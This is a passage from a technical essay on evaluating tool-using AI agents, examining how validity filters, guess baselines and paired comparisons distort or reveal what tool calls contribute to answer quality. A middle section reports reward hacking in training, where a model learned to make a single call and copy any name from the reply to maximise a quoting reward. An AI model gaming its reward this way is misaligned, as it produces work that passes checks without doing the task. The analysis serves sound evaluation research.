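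The rate also seems to cover more than each run's final query. An empty final answer scores zero, so if 75.5% of SPINACH's final queries had come back empty, its F1 could not have exceeded 24.5, but it was 34.4. The rate presumably includes exploratory queries, so a run with several empty results may still end with a good one.

Sometimes an empty result is correct. Dobriy and colleagues split each of their datasets across several databases. One question asks how many ships were captured, and all the captured ships happen to be in one database. An agent that checks every database will get one useful reply and several empty ones, and it needs the empty ones to know that its count is complete. Some queries, 4.84% of the benchmark, have no matches at all. A filter that accepts only non-empty results would drop an agent's run on such a query even if the agent did everything right.

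The same finding can also count as empty or non-empty depending on the form of the query. If no ship was captured, a query for a list returns an empty list, a query for a number returns 0 and a yes-or-no query returns "false". A filter that only checks for content will reject the list and accept the other two. This may account for a little of SAGA's improvement, because the system steers the model towards yes-or-no queries when the question calls for them.

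An empty result often just means that the query was bad. In Sun and Kazakov's database, at least 99% of faulty calls return the same bare empty list, whether the agent named the wrong item, the wrong relation or both. Their best model had 818 wrong runs in which every reply was empty or unrelated to the path to the answer. In 89.1% of these runs, the first call named the right item but the wrong relation, and that relation was usually within one edit of a correct one.

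Correcting such slips doesn't necessarily lead to a correct answer. When Sun and Kazakov inserted a correct relation into every call in the test set, accuracy rose only from 39.99% to 40.19%, probably because most of these questions take several steps and a later step can still fail.

If the benchmark supplies a reference query for each question, an evaluator can run that query to separate the two kinds of empty result. When the reference query also returns nothing, the agent's empty result is a finding and should count as content. Without a reference query, the evaluator can use the same tool to request something known to be in the database. A good reply shows that the tool was working, but not that the agent looked in the right place. For example, the agent in Flynt's study that denied a wiki page existed had a working search tool.

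### New and relevant content

The strictest threshold requires some knowledge of what the agent should have found. Liu and colleagues can apply it because they generated their tools and tasks with a program and can list every valid path to an answer. They count a tool call as a progress call if it produces a new value that at least one of those paths needs. Of the different kinds of information that Gemini-3.1-Pro obtained from its calls, 91.47% lay on a path to the answer, compared with 72.92% for GPT-5.4 and 35.31% for Qwen3-8B.

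A filter that requires one relevant result would still keep at least 72.4% of GPT-5.4's failed runs. In those runs, the agent made at least one progress call, then left every valid path and never made progress again.

Fuchs and colleagues report an information-gain rate and the rates of invalid calls and made-up submissions. They also record whether the correct GitHub item ever appeared in the agent's results. In 70% to 92% of the stronger models' failures, the item never appeared. When it did appear, these models chose it 87% to 91% of the time. On this benchmark, whether a search returned the target is therefore far more informative than whether it returned anything. The check requires an answer key, and it works because each reference has exactly one correct item.

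Counting valid calls is a poor substitute for checking relevance, because an agent that knows less about where to look can make more calls and so score higher. When GPT-5.2 had only the addresses of the databases in *Agentic SPARQL*, it made 11.1 queries per run, and in about nine out of ten successful runs it consulted every database although fewer would have been enough. With a one-sentence description of each database, it made 6.2 queries per run and its accuracy rose slightly, from 42.1% to 45.4%.

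### Training a model on a validity rule

A validity rule is easy to compute, so it is tempting to use it as a training reward too. Sun and Kazakov tried several versions of this. Their questions come from Complex WebQuestions and usually take several steps to answer, and the facts come from Freebase, a large graph database. Two of the model's four commands list the relations that lead out of or into an item, and the other two list the items at the other end of a relation. Items appear as codes such as m.0d3k14. During training, the model receives a reward for each attempt at a question and gradually shifts towards behaviour that earns more reward.

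One reward gave credit for the answer, for well-formed calls, for queries that used a relevant relation and for calls that matched the model's stated reasoning. The model learned to make one call per question, always with the only command that never returns an empty list. It answered 32.5% of questions correctly, but the answer was both correct and among the items the database returned in only one of 3,531 runs.

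That last figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because the command lists relations, not items, so its output contained almost nothing the model could have quoted. The guess baseline is better evidence, since with 16 attempts per question the model scored 0.4 points lower with the tools than without them. A filter that requires one non-empty reply would have kept most of these runs, even though the calls didn't measurably help.

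The most accurate 7B model was trained differently. It first learned from successful runs by an earlier version, and was then trained with a reward for varied, non-empty tool calls. The table shows its results on 200 questions, counting a question as solved if any attempt is right.

| Attempts per question | 1 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With tools | 38.41% | 44.17% | 46.28% | 48.00% |
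| Without tools | 26.41% | 31.97% | 34.32% | 36.50% |
| Difference (points) | 12.0 | 12.2 | 12.0 | 11.5 |

A single attempt with tools beat sixteen attempts without them, so extra chances to guess can't explain the gain. The lift may still be somewhat too large, because this model had learned to search on every question and may answer from memory less well than if it had trained without tools. On the full test set, only 5.81% of its answers were both correct and quoted from a reply, about half the lift in the table. Either the database helped in ways that a search for quoted names doesn't detect, or the arm without tools understates what the model knows.

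The reward that gave the paper its title went further. A quarter of it depended on this ratio:

productive calls / all calls

A call counted as productive if the reply was non-empty and at least one item in it appeared word for word in the final answer. This test is close to a validity filter with a simple relevance check, and it needs no answer key. It worked at first, as the share of answers that were correct and quoted from a reply rose from 3.77% to 9.57% over 250 training steps, while the model kept making three calls per question.

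Within the next 50 steps, the model dropped to one call per question, and its strict accuracy fell from 39.51% to zero. Its accuracy on a looser measure, which accepts any output containing the correct answer, fell from 46.13% to 12.14%. The collapse happened with all four random seeds.

Sun and Kazakov suggest that the model had found a shortcut. If it makes three calls and quotes from one, the ratio is 1/3, but it can get a ratio of 1 by making one call, copying any name from the reply and stopping, whether or not the name answers the question. The reward records fit this hypothesis well, because the total reward peaked at step 300, when strict accuracy had already reached zero.

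They then tried two changes, testing each on 200 questions. The first replaced empty replies with messages indicating whether the item was missing from the database or the relation was unavailable for that item. With a reward that did not depend on quoting, the best accuracy was 37.0% and 36.5% in two training runs, against 34.0% in a comparison run. The difference is five or six questions, which could easily be chance. With the quoting reward, both runs still collapsed by step 150.

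Better messages may help a little, but they did not prevent the collapse. This counts against the paper's broader argument that models struggle to learn this kind of tool largely because its empty replies are uninformative, whereas a Python error shows which line failed. Sun and Kazakov point out that the messages also gave the model more text to quote, so the test does not fully isolate the effect of more informative replies.

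The second change kept the database the same but required the model to make at least two distinct calls that returned something to earn the quoting reward. Three training runs continued to steps 300, 350 and 400 without the collapse. The model still made three calls per question and quoted some correct answers from the replies. The single-call shortcut was therefore a cause of the collapse.

The two-call rule reduces the reward for the shortcut but doesn't eliminate it. A model could still earn half of the quoting reward by making one throwaway call and copying a name from another reply, and nobody knows whether it would have learned to do so after step 400. These results also come from one small model on one dataset. But rewarding valid calls encourages a model to produce calls that merely pass the test, and an evaluator who then applies the same test will get a high pass rate that means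 very little. It is safer to keep the evaluation rule out of the reward and to compare the model with its guess baseline at short intervals throughout training, since this collapse took no more than 50 steps.

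## How does the filter change the apparent link between interaction and answer quality?

A validity filter can reverse the conclusion an evaluator draws from a set of traces. Runs with tool calls may look worse than runs without them before filtering and better afterwards, even though no answer or grade has changed. The following example and its numbers are made up.

### One hundred constructed runs

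Suppose an agent with a search tool answers 100 questions once each.

| What happened in the run | Runs | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No call | 40 | 24 | 60% |
| Only failed or empty calls | 30 | 9 | 30% |
| One valid call | 10 | 5 | 50% |
| Three valid calls | 10 | 7 | 70% |
| Five valid calls | 10 | 9 | 90% |

Without a filter, the evaluator compares the 60 runs that contain a call with the 40 that don't. The runs with a call are right 50% of the time and the others 60%, so calling the tool looks harmful. The filter drops the 30 runs in which every call failed or came back empty. The remaining 30 runs with calls are right 70% of the time, so the tool now looks helpful. Accuracy also rises with the number of valid calls, which looks like further evidence that the calls work.

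Neither comparison measures what the tool contributed, because the agent decided when to call it and the groups contain different questions. To measure the contribution, the evaluator needs the guess baseline for the same questions. The next table gives two possible baselines, A and B, that fit the same traces equally well.

| Group | Correct with the tool available | Correct guesses, A | Lift, A | Correct guesses, B | Lift, B |
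|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No call (40) | 24 | 24 | 0 | 24 | 0 |
| Only failed or empty calls (30) | 9 | 9 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| Valid calls (30) | 21 | 12 | 30 points | 21 | 0 |

Under baseline A, the valid calls helped a lot. The failed calls did no harm, since the model also gets only 9 of those 30 questions right without the tool. Accuracy over all 100 questions rises by 9 points, because the tool helped only on the 30 questions with valid calls.

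Under baseline B, the model guesses 5, 7 and 9 of the questions right in the groups with one, three and five valid calls, so the tool contributed nothing. The filtered accuracy is still 70% and still rises from 50% to 90% with more valid calls, but only because the agent happened to search more on questions it could already answer. Valid calls also brought no measurable benefit in a real case described earlier, in which a model that Sun and Kazakov trained called a tool on every question.

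The filter also changes the correlation between the number of calls and whether the answer is correct. The calculation assumes that each of the 30 unsuccessful runs contains three failed calls, and that the runs with valid calls contain no failed ones.

| Runs included | Calls counted | Correlation with a correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 | All | 0.01 |
| All 100 | Valid only | 0.27 |
| The 30 with a valid call | Valid only | 0.36 |

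If the unsuccessful runs had contained five failed calls each, the first correlation would have been −0.12, and the other two would not have changed. Filtering also reduces precision. With only 30 runs, the 95% confidence interval around 0.36 extends from about 0 to 0.63.

### Runs with no calls

In the constructed example, accuracy rises by 10 points per valid call among the 30 runs that have at least one. Extending that line back to zero calls predicts 40% accuracy, but the 40 zero-call runs are right 60% of the time, because the agent skipped the tool on questions it found easy. Dropping those 40 runs raises the slope from 5.6 points per call to 10, which makes the link look stronger.

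The filter has the opposite effect when guessing can't succeed. *E-Bench* (Zheng, Zou and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on 323 tasks in simulated versions of a game, a music service and a meeting planner. Every task requires at least three changes to a database, and an agent passes only if the final database is exactly right, so a run without a call always fails. Such runs combine zero calls with zero success, which steepens the slope, so a filter that removed them would make the link look weaker. The direction of the change depends on how well the model guesses when it makes no call.

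### Failed calls

Failed calls blur the link if the evaluator counts them together with valid ones. Let V be the number of valid calls in a run, F the number of failed calls and Y the score. If F is independent of both V and Y, then

corr(V + F, Y) = corr(V, Y) × sd(V) / sd(V + F)

where sd is the standard deviation. The failed calls add nothing to the covariance with Y, but they make the call counts more spread out, and a correlation divides by that spread. If sd(V) is 2 and sd(F) is 1.5, then sd(V + F) is 2.5, because the variances add. The factor is 0.8, and a correlation of 0.30 shrinks to 0.24.

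Statisticians call this attenuation. It is usually modest, and it can't change the sign of a correlation because the factor is always positive. The number of failed calls would have to vary about eight times as much as the number of valid ones to shrink a correlation from 0.40 to 0.05. If an evaluator finds almost no correlation between calls and quality, random failures are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

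In practice, failures are often related to quality. *The Tool Decathlon* (2025), a benchmark of long, realistic tasks with many tools, found that most models were less successful when they made more tool-call errors, and the link was strongest for GPT-5. The paper attributes this to models misunderstanding the tools, but a hard task could also cause both the errors and the failure. In the insurance benchmark described earlier, by contrast, the number of errors had little to do with accuracy.

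When failures do go with wrong answers, the formula gains a negative term:

corr(V + F, Y) = [cov(V, Y) + cov(F, Y)] / [sd(V + F) × sd(Y)]

Counting every call can then hide or reverse a positive link, as in the constructed example, and removing the failed calls raises the correlation more than it would if they only attenuated it.

Dropping runs removes only some of the failed calls. *FinTrace* (2026), a study of agents on long financial tasks, uses a run-level filter to clean its training data. The filter discards a run if every tool response is empty, but keeps a run with only some empty responses, because most of those runs show the agent recovering by trying another tool or other arguments. This is sensible for training, but an evaluator who applies the same filter and counts every call in the remaining runs will still include many unsuccessful ones, mostly from runs where the agent persisted.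 Counting each stage separately, as in the algorithm given earlier, avoids this.

### Hard questions attract more calls

Agents usually stop searching once they find an answer, so long runs are more common on hard questions. Extra calls can therefore look harmful even when they help. Here is another constructed example, in which every call is valid.

| | Two calls | Six calls |
|---|---|---|
| Easy questions | 32 of 40 correct (80%) | 9 of 10 correct (90%) |
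| Hard questions | 2 of 10 correct (20%) | 16 of 40 correct (40%) |
| All questions | 34 of 50 correct (68%) | 25 of 50 correct (50%) |

The runs with six calls do better on both easy and hard questions, but worse overall because most of them are on hard questions. A validity filter doesn't change this table.

*Online Video Agent Harness for Long Video Understanding* (2026) describes this problem in its own data. The agent answers questions about long videos and can read subtitles or inspect the images. Sessions that used subtitle or text-search tools were 3.6 to 6.6 points more accurate, depending on the tool. No other kind of tool was associated with higher accuracy. The agent turns to visual inspection when a question is hard to answer, so the visual tools are associated with harder questions, and the sessions without them include many short, easy ones. The paper concludes that its correlations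 mostly reflect which questions lead the agent to use which tools, not how much each tool helps.

Splitting the questions by difficulty reduces the problem if the evaluator has a good measure of difficulty. The model's own guess score is one such measure, but two questions the model can't guess may still differ greatly in how hard they are to look up.

### The filter selects questions

A search returns something only if the tool has relevant data. Suppose a database has detailed records on large companies and almost none on small ones. The runs that pass the filter will mostly be about large companies, which a model is also more likely to know about from its training. The high accuracy of these runs may then come more from the choice of questions than from the database. The guess baseline can correct for this, but only if the evaluator calculates it on the questions from those runs, not on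 the whole benchmark.

The filter also selects different questions for different agents. *ToolCUA* (2026) trained an agent that operates a computer by clicking through its screens or by calling tools. On tasks where tools are useful, the agent averaged 2.11 tool calls when it succeeded and 0.12 when it failed. At most 12% of the failed runs therefore contained any call, so a validity filter would discard at least 88% of these failures and make the agent look far more reliable than it is. Claude-4-Sonnet often called tools in its failed runs, so the filter would probably hide fewer of its failures. Comparing the two agents' success rates after filtering would unfairly favor ToolCUA.

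Even the wording of a prompt can change which questions the filter keeps. *Prompt Sensitivity in Tool-Augmented Model Comparisons* points out that a model may call tools equally often under two wordings but on different questions. If it searches on 60 of 100 questions under each wording, the two filtered sets could share as few as 20 questions.

Some studies select runs by their outcome as well. *Beyond Task Success* (2026), a benchmark of how efficiently agents use tools, labels each call as effective, redundant, repeated or an error, and reports the average share of effective calls. Runs with no calls count towards accuracy but have no share to average, and the main efficiency summary covers only successful runs. An agent that solves only the easiest tasks could therefore have an excellent efficiency score. The summary also can't show whether effective calls make success more likely, because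 it includes no failed runs.

For these reasons, the filtered result should not replace the unfiltered one. An evaluator can report the number of runs, accuracy and guess score for each group, as in the first example, so readers can see how many runs the filter removed and how those runs performed.

### Correlations in published studies

No published study seems to report the correlation between interaction and answer quality on the same runs before and after a validity filter, so we can only infer the filter's effect in real evaluations from the mechanisms above. Several studies report how tool use relates to answer quality, but the data points in their correlations represent different things.

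A correlation across models uses one average per model and shows whether models that make more calls also score higher. A correlation across questions uses one point per question, so differences in difficulty strongly affect it. A correlation across repeated runs of one question by one model comes closest to testing whether another call helps, because the model and the question stay the same.

Zhu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *GSM-Agent*, show that a correlation across models can be misleading. They took grade-school maths problems, moved the facts into separate documents and made agents search for them. o3 averaged 13.33 searches per problem and scored 68%, while Llama-4-Scout averaged 2.07 and scored 13%. The correlation between searches and accuracy across all 12 models is about 0.95, calculated from the published averages. But when they prompted three open models to keep searching whenever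 the models tried to stop, accuracy improved only marginally. The stronger models probably search more because they are better at noticing what is missing and at writing useful queries, and a weak model doesn't gain those abilities by searching for longer.

Some of the correct answers in GSM-Agent also came without all the evidence. Every model's accuracy was higher than the share of problems on which it found all the relevant documents. DeepSeek-V3 found all of them on 8% of problems but answered 19% correctly, so more than half of its correct answers came without the full evidence. It averaged 0.94 searches per problem, so on some problems it made none. GSM-Agent compares these scores with those of models given every document, but not with a guess baseline, so it isn't clear how many of the answers were guesses.

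*SLR-Eval* (2026) found almost no correlation across models between the number of tool calls and the score. Its agents review design proposals for large software projects such as Linux and Kubernetes, and their scores depend on how many of the problems and fixes raised by human experts they identify. The rank correlation across 23 agents was 0.05, but with so few agents, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.4 to 0.45.

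The overall figure also combines opposite trends. As reasoning effort increased, scores rose with the number of calls for Claude models and, more weakly, for OpenAI models, but fell as calls increased for Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.6. Part of this decline comes from the scoring rule, which deducts points when an agent contradicts the experts. Without the deduction, Gemini's score stays flat as effort rises, and Grok's falls half as much.

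In SLR-Eval, the cost of running an agent had a rank correlation of 0.80 with its score, while the numbers of tokens and tool calls each had one of 0.05. Cost depends on the number of tokens and their price, so most of its correlation with score must come from price. Expensive models score higher, but this is little evidence about the value of interaction.

E-Bench shows that the interface alone can change the sign of the correlation. Across 33 model-product combinations, the correlation between tool calls and success was 0.57. Within single products, it was 0.86 for the game, 0.61 for the meeting planner and 0.89 for the music service. Zheng and colleagues present this partly as evidence that harder tasks need more interaction. But all the models faced the same tasks within each product, so differences in task difficulty can't explain those three correlations. Their other explanation, that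 models with few calls often act before gathering enough information, fits better.

The study then let the agents write programs that call many tools at once. The average number of calls per task fell from 60.42 to 15.86, every model's success rate rose, and the correlation became −0.36. A program that looks up fifty records counts as one call, so the count no longer measures how much information an agent gathered. A validity filter has the same problem, because it will record one valid interaction even if 49 of the 50 lookups fail, as long as the program returns something. To apply the filter properly, the evaluator has to log the calls made inside the program.

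*Scaling Agents via Continual Pre-training* (2025) pooled runs on four search benchmarks and grouped them by number of tool calls. Accuracy was 66.7% with no calls, 81.3% with a few and 17.5% with more than 40. The paper interprets the lower score without calls as a sign that the model benefits from tools, but the zero-call group was very small and contained different questions. The low score above 40 calls probably reflects difficulty, since BrowseComp questions generally need longer searches than many of the others. Filtering out the zero-call runs would leave a more consistent decline in accuracy as calls increase, so the filter would make interaction look worse, if it had any noticeable effect.

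*ReTool-Video* (2026), which tests a video agent on three benchmarks, comes closest to comparing results before and after filtering. Accuracy was stable between one and four calls and did not rise steadily beyond that. It was more strongly related to the share of calls that succeeded than to the number of calls. This supports the idea that failed calls obscure the link between interaction and answer quality, but the paper shows the relationship only in a chart, without a coefficient. It also uses the success rate per call rather than a count of valid calls.

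In ReTool-Video, tools raised the agent's scores substantially even though the number of calls was only weakly linked to answer quality. Before its final stage of training, the agent scored 74.6% with tools and 47.6% without them on MLVU, the benchmark with long videos, a gain of 27.0 points. The gains on the other two benchmarks were 18.7 and 15.9 points. Tools can help this much even if later calls add little to the first.

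A straight-line correlation can also miss a real pattern. In *AppWorld-UL* (2026), agents that operate apps can ask the user for missing information. In failed tasks they asked either too few questions or too many, and these errors can cancel out in a correlation between success and the number of questions. In successful tasks they asked all the expected questions, and 80% to 91% of their questions were expected ones. *AppWorld-UL* therefore found a strong link between success and asking the right questions.

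Measures of tool-use quality also correlate with answer quality in Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues' *TerraBench* (2026), a set of 403 Earth-science tasks with numerical answers. The correlation with the answer score was 0.359 for choosing the right tools, 0.357 for using them in the right order and 0.193 for supplying the right arguments. The study doesn't report a correlation for the number of calls. It defines separate rates for well-formed calls and successful calls, but the two rates were identical in its logs, so we can't tell from them whether filtering by execution would give a different result from filtering by format.

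Sometimes the score itself partly creates the link between interaction and answer quality. *InterTab* (2026) trains an agent to answer questions about images of tables, using a reward that penalizes too many calls. Beyond seven calls, the average reward falls even when the answers remain highly accurate. An evaluator who used that reward to measure answer quality would find that extra calls are harmful, but only because of the penalty. It is safer to correlate calls with correctness alone.

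None of these studies reports the correlation across repeated runs of the same question, although some ran each question several times. Even that correlation wouldn't isolate the effect of extra calls. An agent may make three calls in one run because it finds the right page at once, and fifteen in another because its first queries fail. The bad start leads to both the extra calls and a higher chance of a wrong answer.

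### Comparing each question with its own baseline

A better design compares the agent's answer to each question with the same model's answer without tools. *OpenVLHarness* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison on 22 benchmarks of questions about images. Its agent can locate objects in an image, zoom in, measure depth, search the web and run code. The tool-use analysis covers about 123,000 runs by five models. Fewer than 1% of the tool calls returned an error, so the runs with at least one call are nearly the same as the runs with at least one error-free call, though such a call can still return nothing useful.

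The zero-call runs, in which the agent called no tool, provide a check on the design. The only intended difference between the two arms in these runs is the agent's longer prompt, so the lift on these questions should be close to zero. The table shows the published figures and, in the last column, the lift they imply for questions with a call.

| Model | Questions without a call | Lift without a call | Lift on all questions | Lift with a call (calculated) |
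|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 28.9% | −1.8 | 10.1 | 14.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 6.2% | −1.6 | 8.4 | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 25.3% | −0.5 | 9.8 | 13.3 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 4.8% | −0.2 | 8.4 | 8.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2.6% | 1.8 | 6.2 | 6.4 |

The lifts without a call are small, which suggests that the difference in prompts, and any unnoticed difference in grading, had little effect. Zhou and colleagues interpret the slightly negative values for the two Qwen models as a sign that having tool descriptions in the prompt slightly reduced performance. Astra's 1.8 is based on only 614 questions. A similar check on E-Bench supports this, since on tasks where a model never used the code tool, its success rate was almost the same whether or not the tool was available.

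The last column also shows that a filter can change a comparison between models even when the evaluator has a baseline. Luna's lift is 1.4 points higher than Sol's over all questions, but 4.5 points higher on questions with a call. Luna skipped its tools on a quarter of the questions and Sol on very few, so the filter removes many more zero-lift questions from Luna's average than from Sol's. The lift on all questions is the right figure for choosing between two agents, while the lift on questions with a call is more useful for judging whether an agent's calls are worth making.

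Pairing each result with the same model's result without tools can reverse the conclusion about a single tool. Luna was right 61.4% of the time when it used image search and about 68.4% of the time on the other questions (calculated from the published totals), so image search seems to go with worse answers. But the image-search questions were hard. Without tools, Luna answered only 34.6% of them correctly, so its lift with tools was 26.7 points. Across the five models, the lift on questions with an image search ranged from 18.9 to 27.1 points.

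These figures don't isolate the effect of image search, because the agent could use other tools in the same run. Zhou and colleagues therefore also report a control for each tool, which is the lift on questions where the agent did not use it. For image search, the controls range from −0.6 to 6.6 points, well below the lifts with the tool. For reading text in images, the controls are higher than the lifts for all five models. Zhou and colleagues suggest that agents use such tools on questions they can't answer from the image alone, so a low lift doesn't prove the tool is ineffective.

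Some of these controls, however, are inconsistent with the published overall results. Qwen3-VL-8B gained 14.3 points on the 54% of questions where it located objects and, according to the control, lost 20.1 points on the rest. The weighted average is a loss of about 1.6 points, but the published overall result is a gain of 10.1. The check on zero-call runs is therefore more reliable evidence than the controls for individual tools.

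The agent's choices can also affect a paired comparison. Questions on which the agent opened a web page had lifts of 17.6 to 33.4 points. An agent usually opens a page after a search has returned something promising, so these are partly the questions on which the search was already going well, and opening the page may account for only part of the lift.

Extra thinking is a less likely explanation for the overall gain. Zhou and colleagues ran Luna without tools at five levels of reasoning effort, and its average score rose only from 44.3 at the lowest to 48.0 at the highest. With OpenVLHarness, it scored 49.9 at the lowest level and 56.5 at medium. Having tools wasn't enough either, since at medium effort Luna scored 43.8 in Codex, OpenAI's coding harness, and 45.8 with no tools.

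## Does a valid tool call mean that the answer came from it?

*With Tools or Because of Tools?* opens with an image agent that is asked what a glove in a photo of street food is made of. The agent writes a short Python program, runs it and answers, but the program only reloads and displays the photo, without cropping or enlarging it. A model with no tools gives the right answer on the first attempt. The agent's call still passes the usual validity filter, because it was well formed, ran without an error and returned an image.

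An agent can also receive the evidence it needs and fail to use it. In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026) gave four open models passages that contained the answer to a BrowseComp-Plus question. In some conditions, the conversation also included a confident wrong answer that the same model had given earlier without any evidence. Including that answer lowered the accuracy of one model, Nemotron, by 16.1 points, although the passages were the same.

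In a separate search experiment, the page with the answer was placed at the top of the agents' first results, but the agents often did not open it. A filter would count such a search as valid and its results as relevant, even though the agent had seen only the page's title and a 500-character preview.

To learn whether an answer came from a tool, an evaluator has to change what the tool contributes and check whether the answer changes. The evaluator can remove the tools, ask for an answer just before and just after each call, or plant a result that the model would not have guessed.

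### Pairing each answer with one given without tools

The simplest test is to compare each answer with the guess baseline for the same question, which gives four cases.

*With Tools or Because of Tools?* makes this comparison for DeepEyesV2 and Thyme, two open agents that write code to crop, enlarge or measure an image. In the arm without tools, the same agent gets a prompt that forbids code. *NoteVQA* (Jiang, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) makes the comparison on 252 everyday questions that people had posted with a photo on Xiaohongshu, a Chinese image-sharing platform. Its agent, built on Qwen3.5-397B, could search the web, open pages and search for images.

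| Case | Without tools | With tools | DeepEyesV2 | Thyme | NoteVQA agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right both ways | Right | Right | 52.3% | 71.3% | 24.6% |
| Wrong both ways | Wrong | Wrong | 29.0% | 20.3% | 51.2% |
| Repaired | Wrong | Right | 9.3% | 4.5% | 13.1% |
| Broken | Right | Wrong | 9.4% | 4.0% | 11.1% |

The first two agents' columns cover only questions on which the agent made a call, and the last covers all 252. The lift (repaired minus broken) is close to zero for DeepEyesV2 and Thyme, and 2.0 points for the NoteVQA agent.

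On NoteVQA, retrieval turned 33 wrong answers right and 28 right answers wrong. If chance alone decided the direction of each of these 61 changes, a split at least this uneven would occur about 60% of the time. The agent set-up can work, since it gained 14 to 43 points on ten other benchmarks, but the tools seldom found anything that helped with these questions. Jiang and colleagues counted useful evidence in 0.12% of 1,623 searches (about 2) and 5.69% of 334 page visits (about 19).

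Even if each of those 21 calls had repaired a different answer, 12 of the 33 repairs would have happened without useful evidence from a search or a page visit. Image searches, which these rates leave out, may explain some of those 12. The others presumably came from chance or from the extra reasoning, so a repaired answer doesn't by itself show that a tool supplied it.

Thyme's results show how large this effect can be. Of the questions Thyme solved with tools available, 96.0% were also solvable without them, either by Thyme itself or by a separate model trained on similar data with no tool calls. The other 4%, about 680 questions, don't measure the tools' contribution, because nearly all of them were solved without a tool call. Thyme called a tool on only 804 questions, fewer than 3% of the total, and by the study's own counts at most 36 of those were among the 680. DeepEyesV2 called a tool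 on almost every question, so its corresponding overlap of 93.2% is more informative.

An evaluator can measure this background noise by running the arm without tools twice and counting the answers that change. Only repairs beyond that number are evidence for the tool.

Reading the traces is a poor substitute for the paired comparison. In *With Tools or Because of Tools?*, a judge model checked three things in every trace that contained a tool call: whether the tool's output was new, whether it was correct, and whether the agent used it properly. A trace that met all three criteria counted as a genuine contribution. But on the questions with such traces, the same agent without tools solved 59.7% for DeepEyesV2 and 79.4% for Thyme. Over all questions with a tool call, the figures were 61.7% and 75.3% (calculated from the table above). The label therefore hardly predicted whether the agent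 needed the tool. People who checked 40% of the traces broadly agreed with the judge, but they were reading the same traces and could not tell any better whether the tool was needed.

The paired test measures whether the agent needed the tool, not where its answer came from. An agent that looks up a date it already knows is right with or without the tool, even if it copies the date from the page. The same is true of an agent that searches only to confirm a correct guess, as *LiveBrowseComp* suggests many web search agents do.

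An evaluator can test whether an agent uses its tool results by blanking them out. *With Tools or Because of Tools?* kept DeepEyesV2's code in the trace but replaced the code's output with an empty placeholder before the agent answered. On ChartQA, a set of questions about charts, the agent scored 88.1% normally, 87.1% with blank results and 83.3% without tools. It therefore kept most of its gain from tools without seeing any results, perhaps because writing code helps the model reason. On MathVerse, a set of maths problems with diagrams, it scored 52.2% normally, 48.0% with blank results and 48.6% without tools, so the gain there did come from the results.

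### Asking for the answer before and after each call

A paired comparison covers a whole run, so it can't show which calls in that run mattered. Liu, Song and colleagues (2026) tested calls one at a time in *ToolGate*. Their agent, built on Qwen3-VL-30B, answers multiple-choice questions about images and has six tools, including ones that read text, detect objects and estimate depth. They asked the model for its best answer so far just before each call and again just after the result arrived. It had to reply with a single option letter, so it couldn't reason first. These extra questions did not affect the rest of the run.

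Of 15,782 calls, 11.8% turned a wrong answer into a right one, 9.9% turned a right answer into a wrong one, and 78.3% changed nothing. The net gain is 1.9 percentage points per call, or roughly 5 points per question at an average of 2.73 calls per question, ignoring any effect of the reasoning between calls.

A call that doesn't immediately change the answer may still matter later. Suppose an agent is asked for the phone number painted on a van in the background of a photo. It first locates the van, but its forced answer stays the same because the number is too small to read. It then crops the photo around the van, reads the number and changes its answer. Only the crop counts as useful under this test, though the agent could not have made it without finding the van. The same applies to multi-step web searches, where a page that identifies a college is of little use until the agent has looked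 up its graduation date.

A call can also make a correct answer more probable without changing it. If the right option is already the model's top choice and its probability rises from 40% to 90%, the answer stays the same, but a later misleading result is less likely to change it. Liu and colleagues recorded the probability of each option, so evaluators who use their method can detect such shifts. They acknowledge that their test can miss benefits that are delayed or spread over several calls.

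They also trained a small classifier to predict, before each call, whether the call would turn a wrong answer right in a run that ended correctly, and used it to block calls that seemed unlikely to do so. When trained on other question sets, the classifier cut the average number of calls from 2.73 to 1.00, while accuracy went from 70.8% to 71.2%. With a larger model, calls fell from 1.34 to 0.20 and accuracy stayed at about 75%. If many of the blocked calls had been useful later, accuracy should have dropped.

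This result may not carry over to search agents. An image agent sees the whole picture from the start, so it can often answer without looking closer. A web search agent with its searches blocked can answer only from memory, which was almost useless on LiveBrowseComp's recent questions.

A model may change its answer after a tool call for reasons other than the content of the result. The extra step may have given it another chance to reason, or receiving any result at all may have made it more confident. Ruling out these explanations requires a control in which the tool returns something uninformative.

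### Replacing the result with a random one

Peng, Liu and colleagues (2026) added this control in *When Should a VLM Look?* for agents that zoom in on parts of an image. They stopped the agent before each call and compared its scores when it answered at once, after seeing the crop it had asked for, and after seeing a random crop of the same size from the same image. The score is the probability the model gives to the correct option, averaged over three crops in the random-crop condition.

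decision value = score with the real crop − score when answering at once

evidence value = score with the real crop − average score with random crops

A call is spurious if either its decision value or its evidence value is 0.05 or less. Suppose the model gives the correct option a probability of 0.60 when it answers immediately, 0.80 after the real crop and 0.78 after random ones. The decision value is 0.20, so the call would pass a before-and-after test. But the call is spurious because random crops helped almost as much as the real one, leaving an evidence value of only 0.02.

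Seven released agents made spurious calls 36.1% to 87.4% of the time, depending on the agent and the benchmark. The lowest figure is based on only about 27 calls, made by Thyme on V\*, a test of finding small details in large photos. The definition of a spurious call is also strict. If the model already gives the correct option a probability of 0.96, a crop can add at most 0.04, so the call counts as spurious even if it was a sensible double-check.

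Peng and colleagues used the two values to train an agent, using a method called CounterCredit. Before training, only 10% to 12% of the agent's calls passed both tests. The agent received 1 point for a correct answer, plus a bonus for calls that passed both tests in a correct run, and lost 0.05 for every other call. Since it could make at most six calls, the penalties could never exceed 0.3, so a correct run always scored higher than a wrong one. An agent that looks at irrelevant pixels or answers wrongly gets no bonus, whereas the quoting reward that ruined Sun and Kazakov's model could be earned by copying any name from a reply.

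On V\*, the trained agent scored 89.5%. An agent trained from the same starting point but rewarded only for correct answers scored 80.1%. The two made almost the same number of calls per question, 1.78 and 1.84, but 31.4% of the first agent's calls were spurious, compared with 82.1% of the second's. This gap in spurious calls proves little, because the first agent's training rewarded the quantities that define the spurious-call rate.

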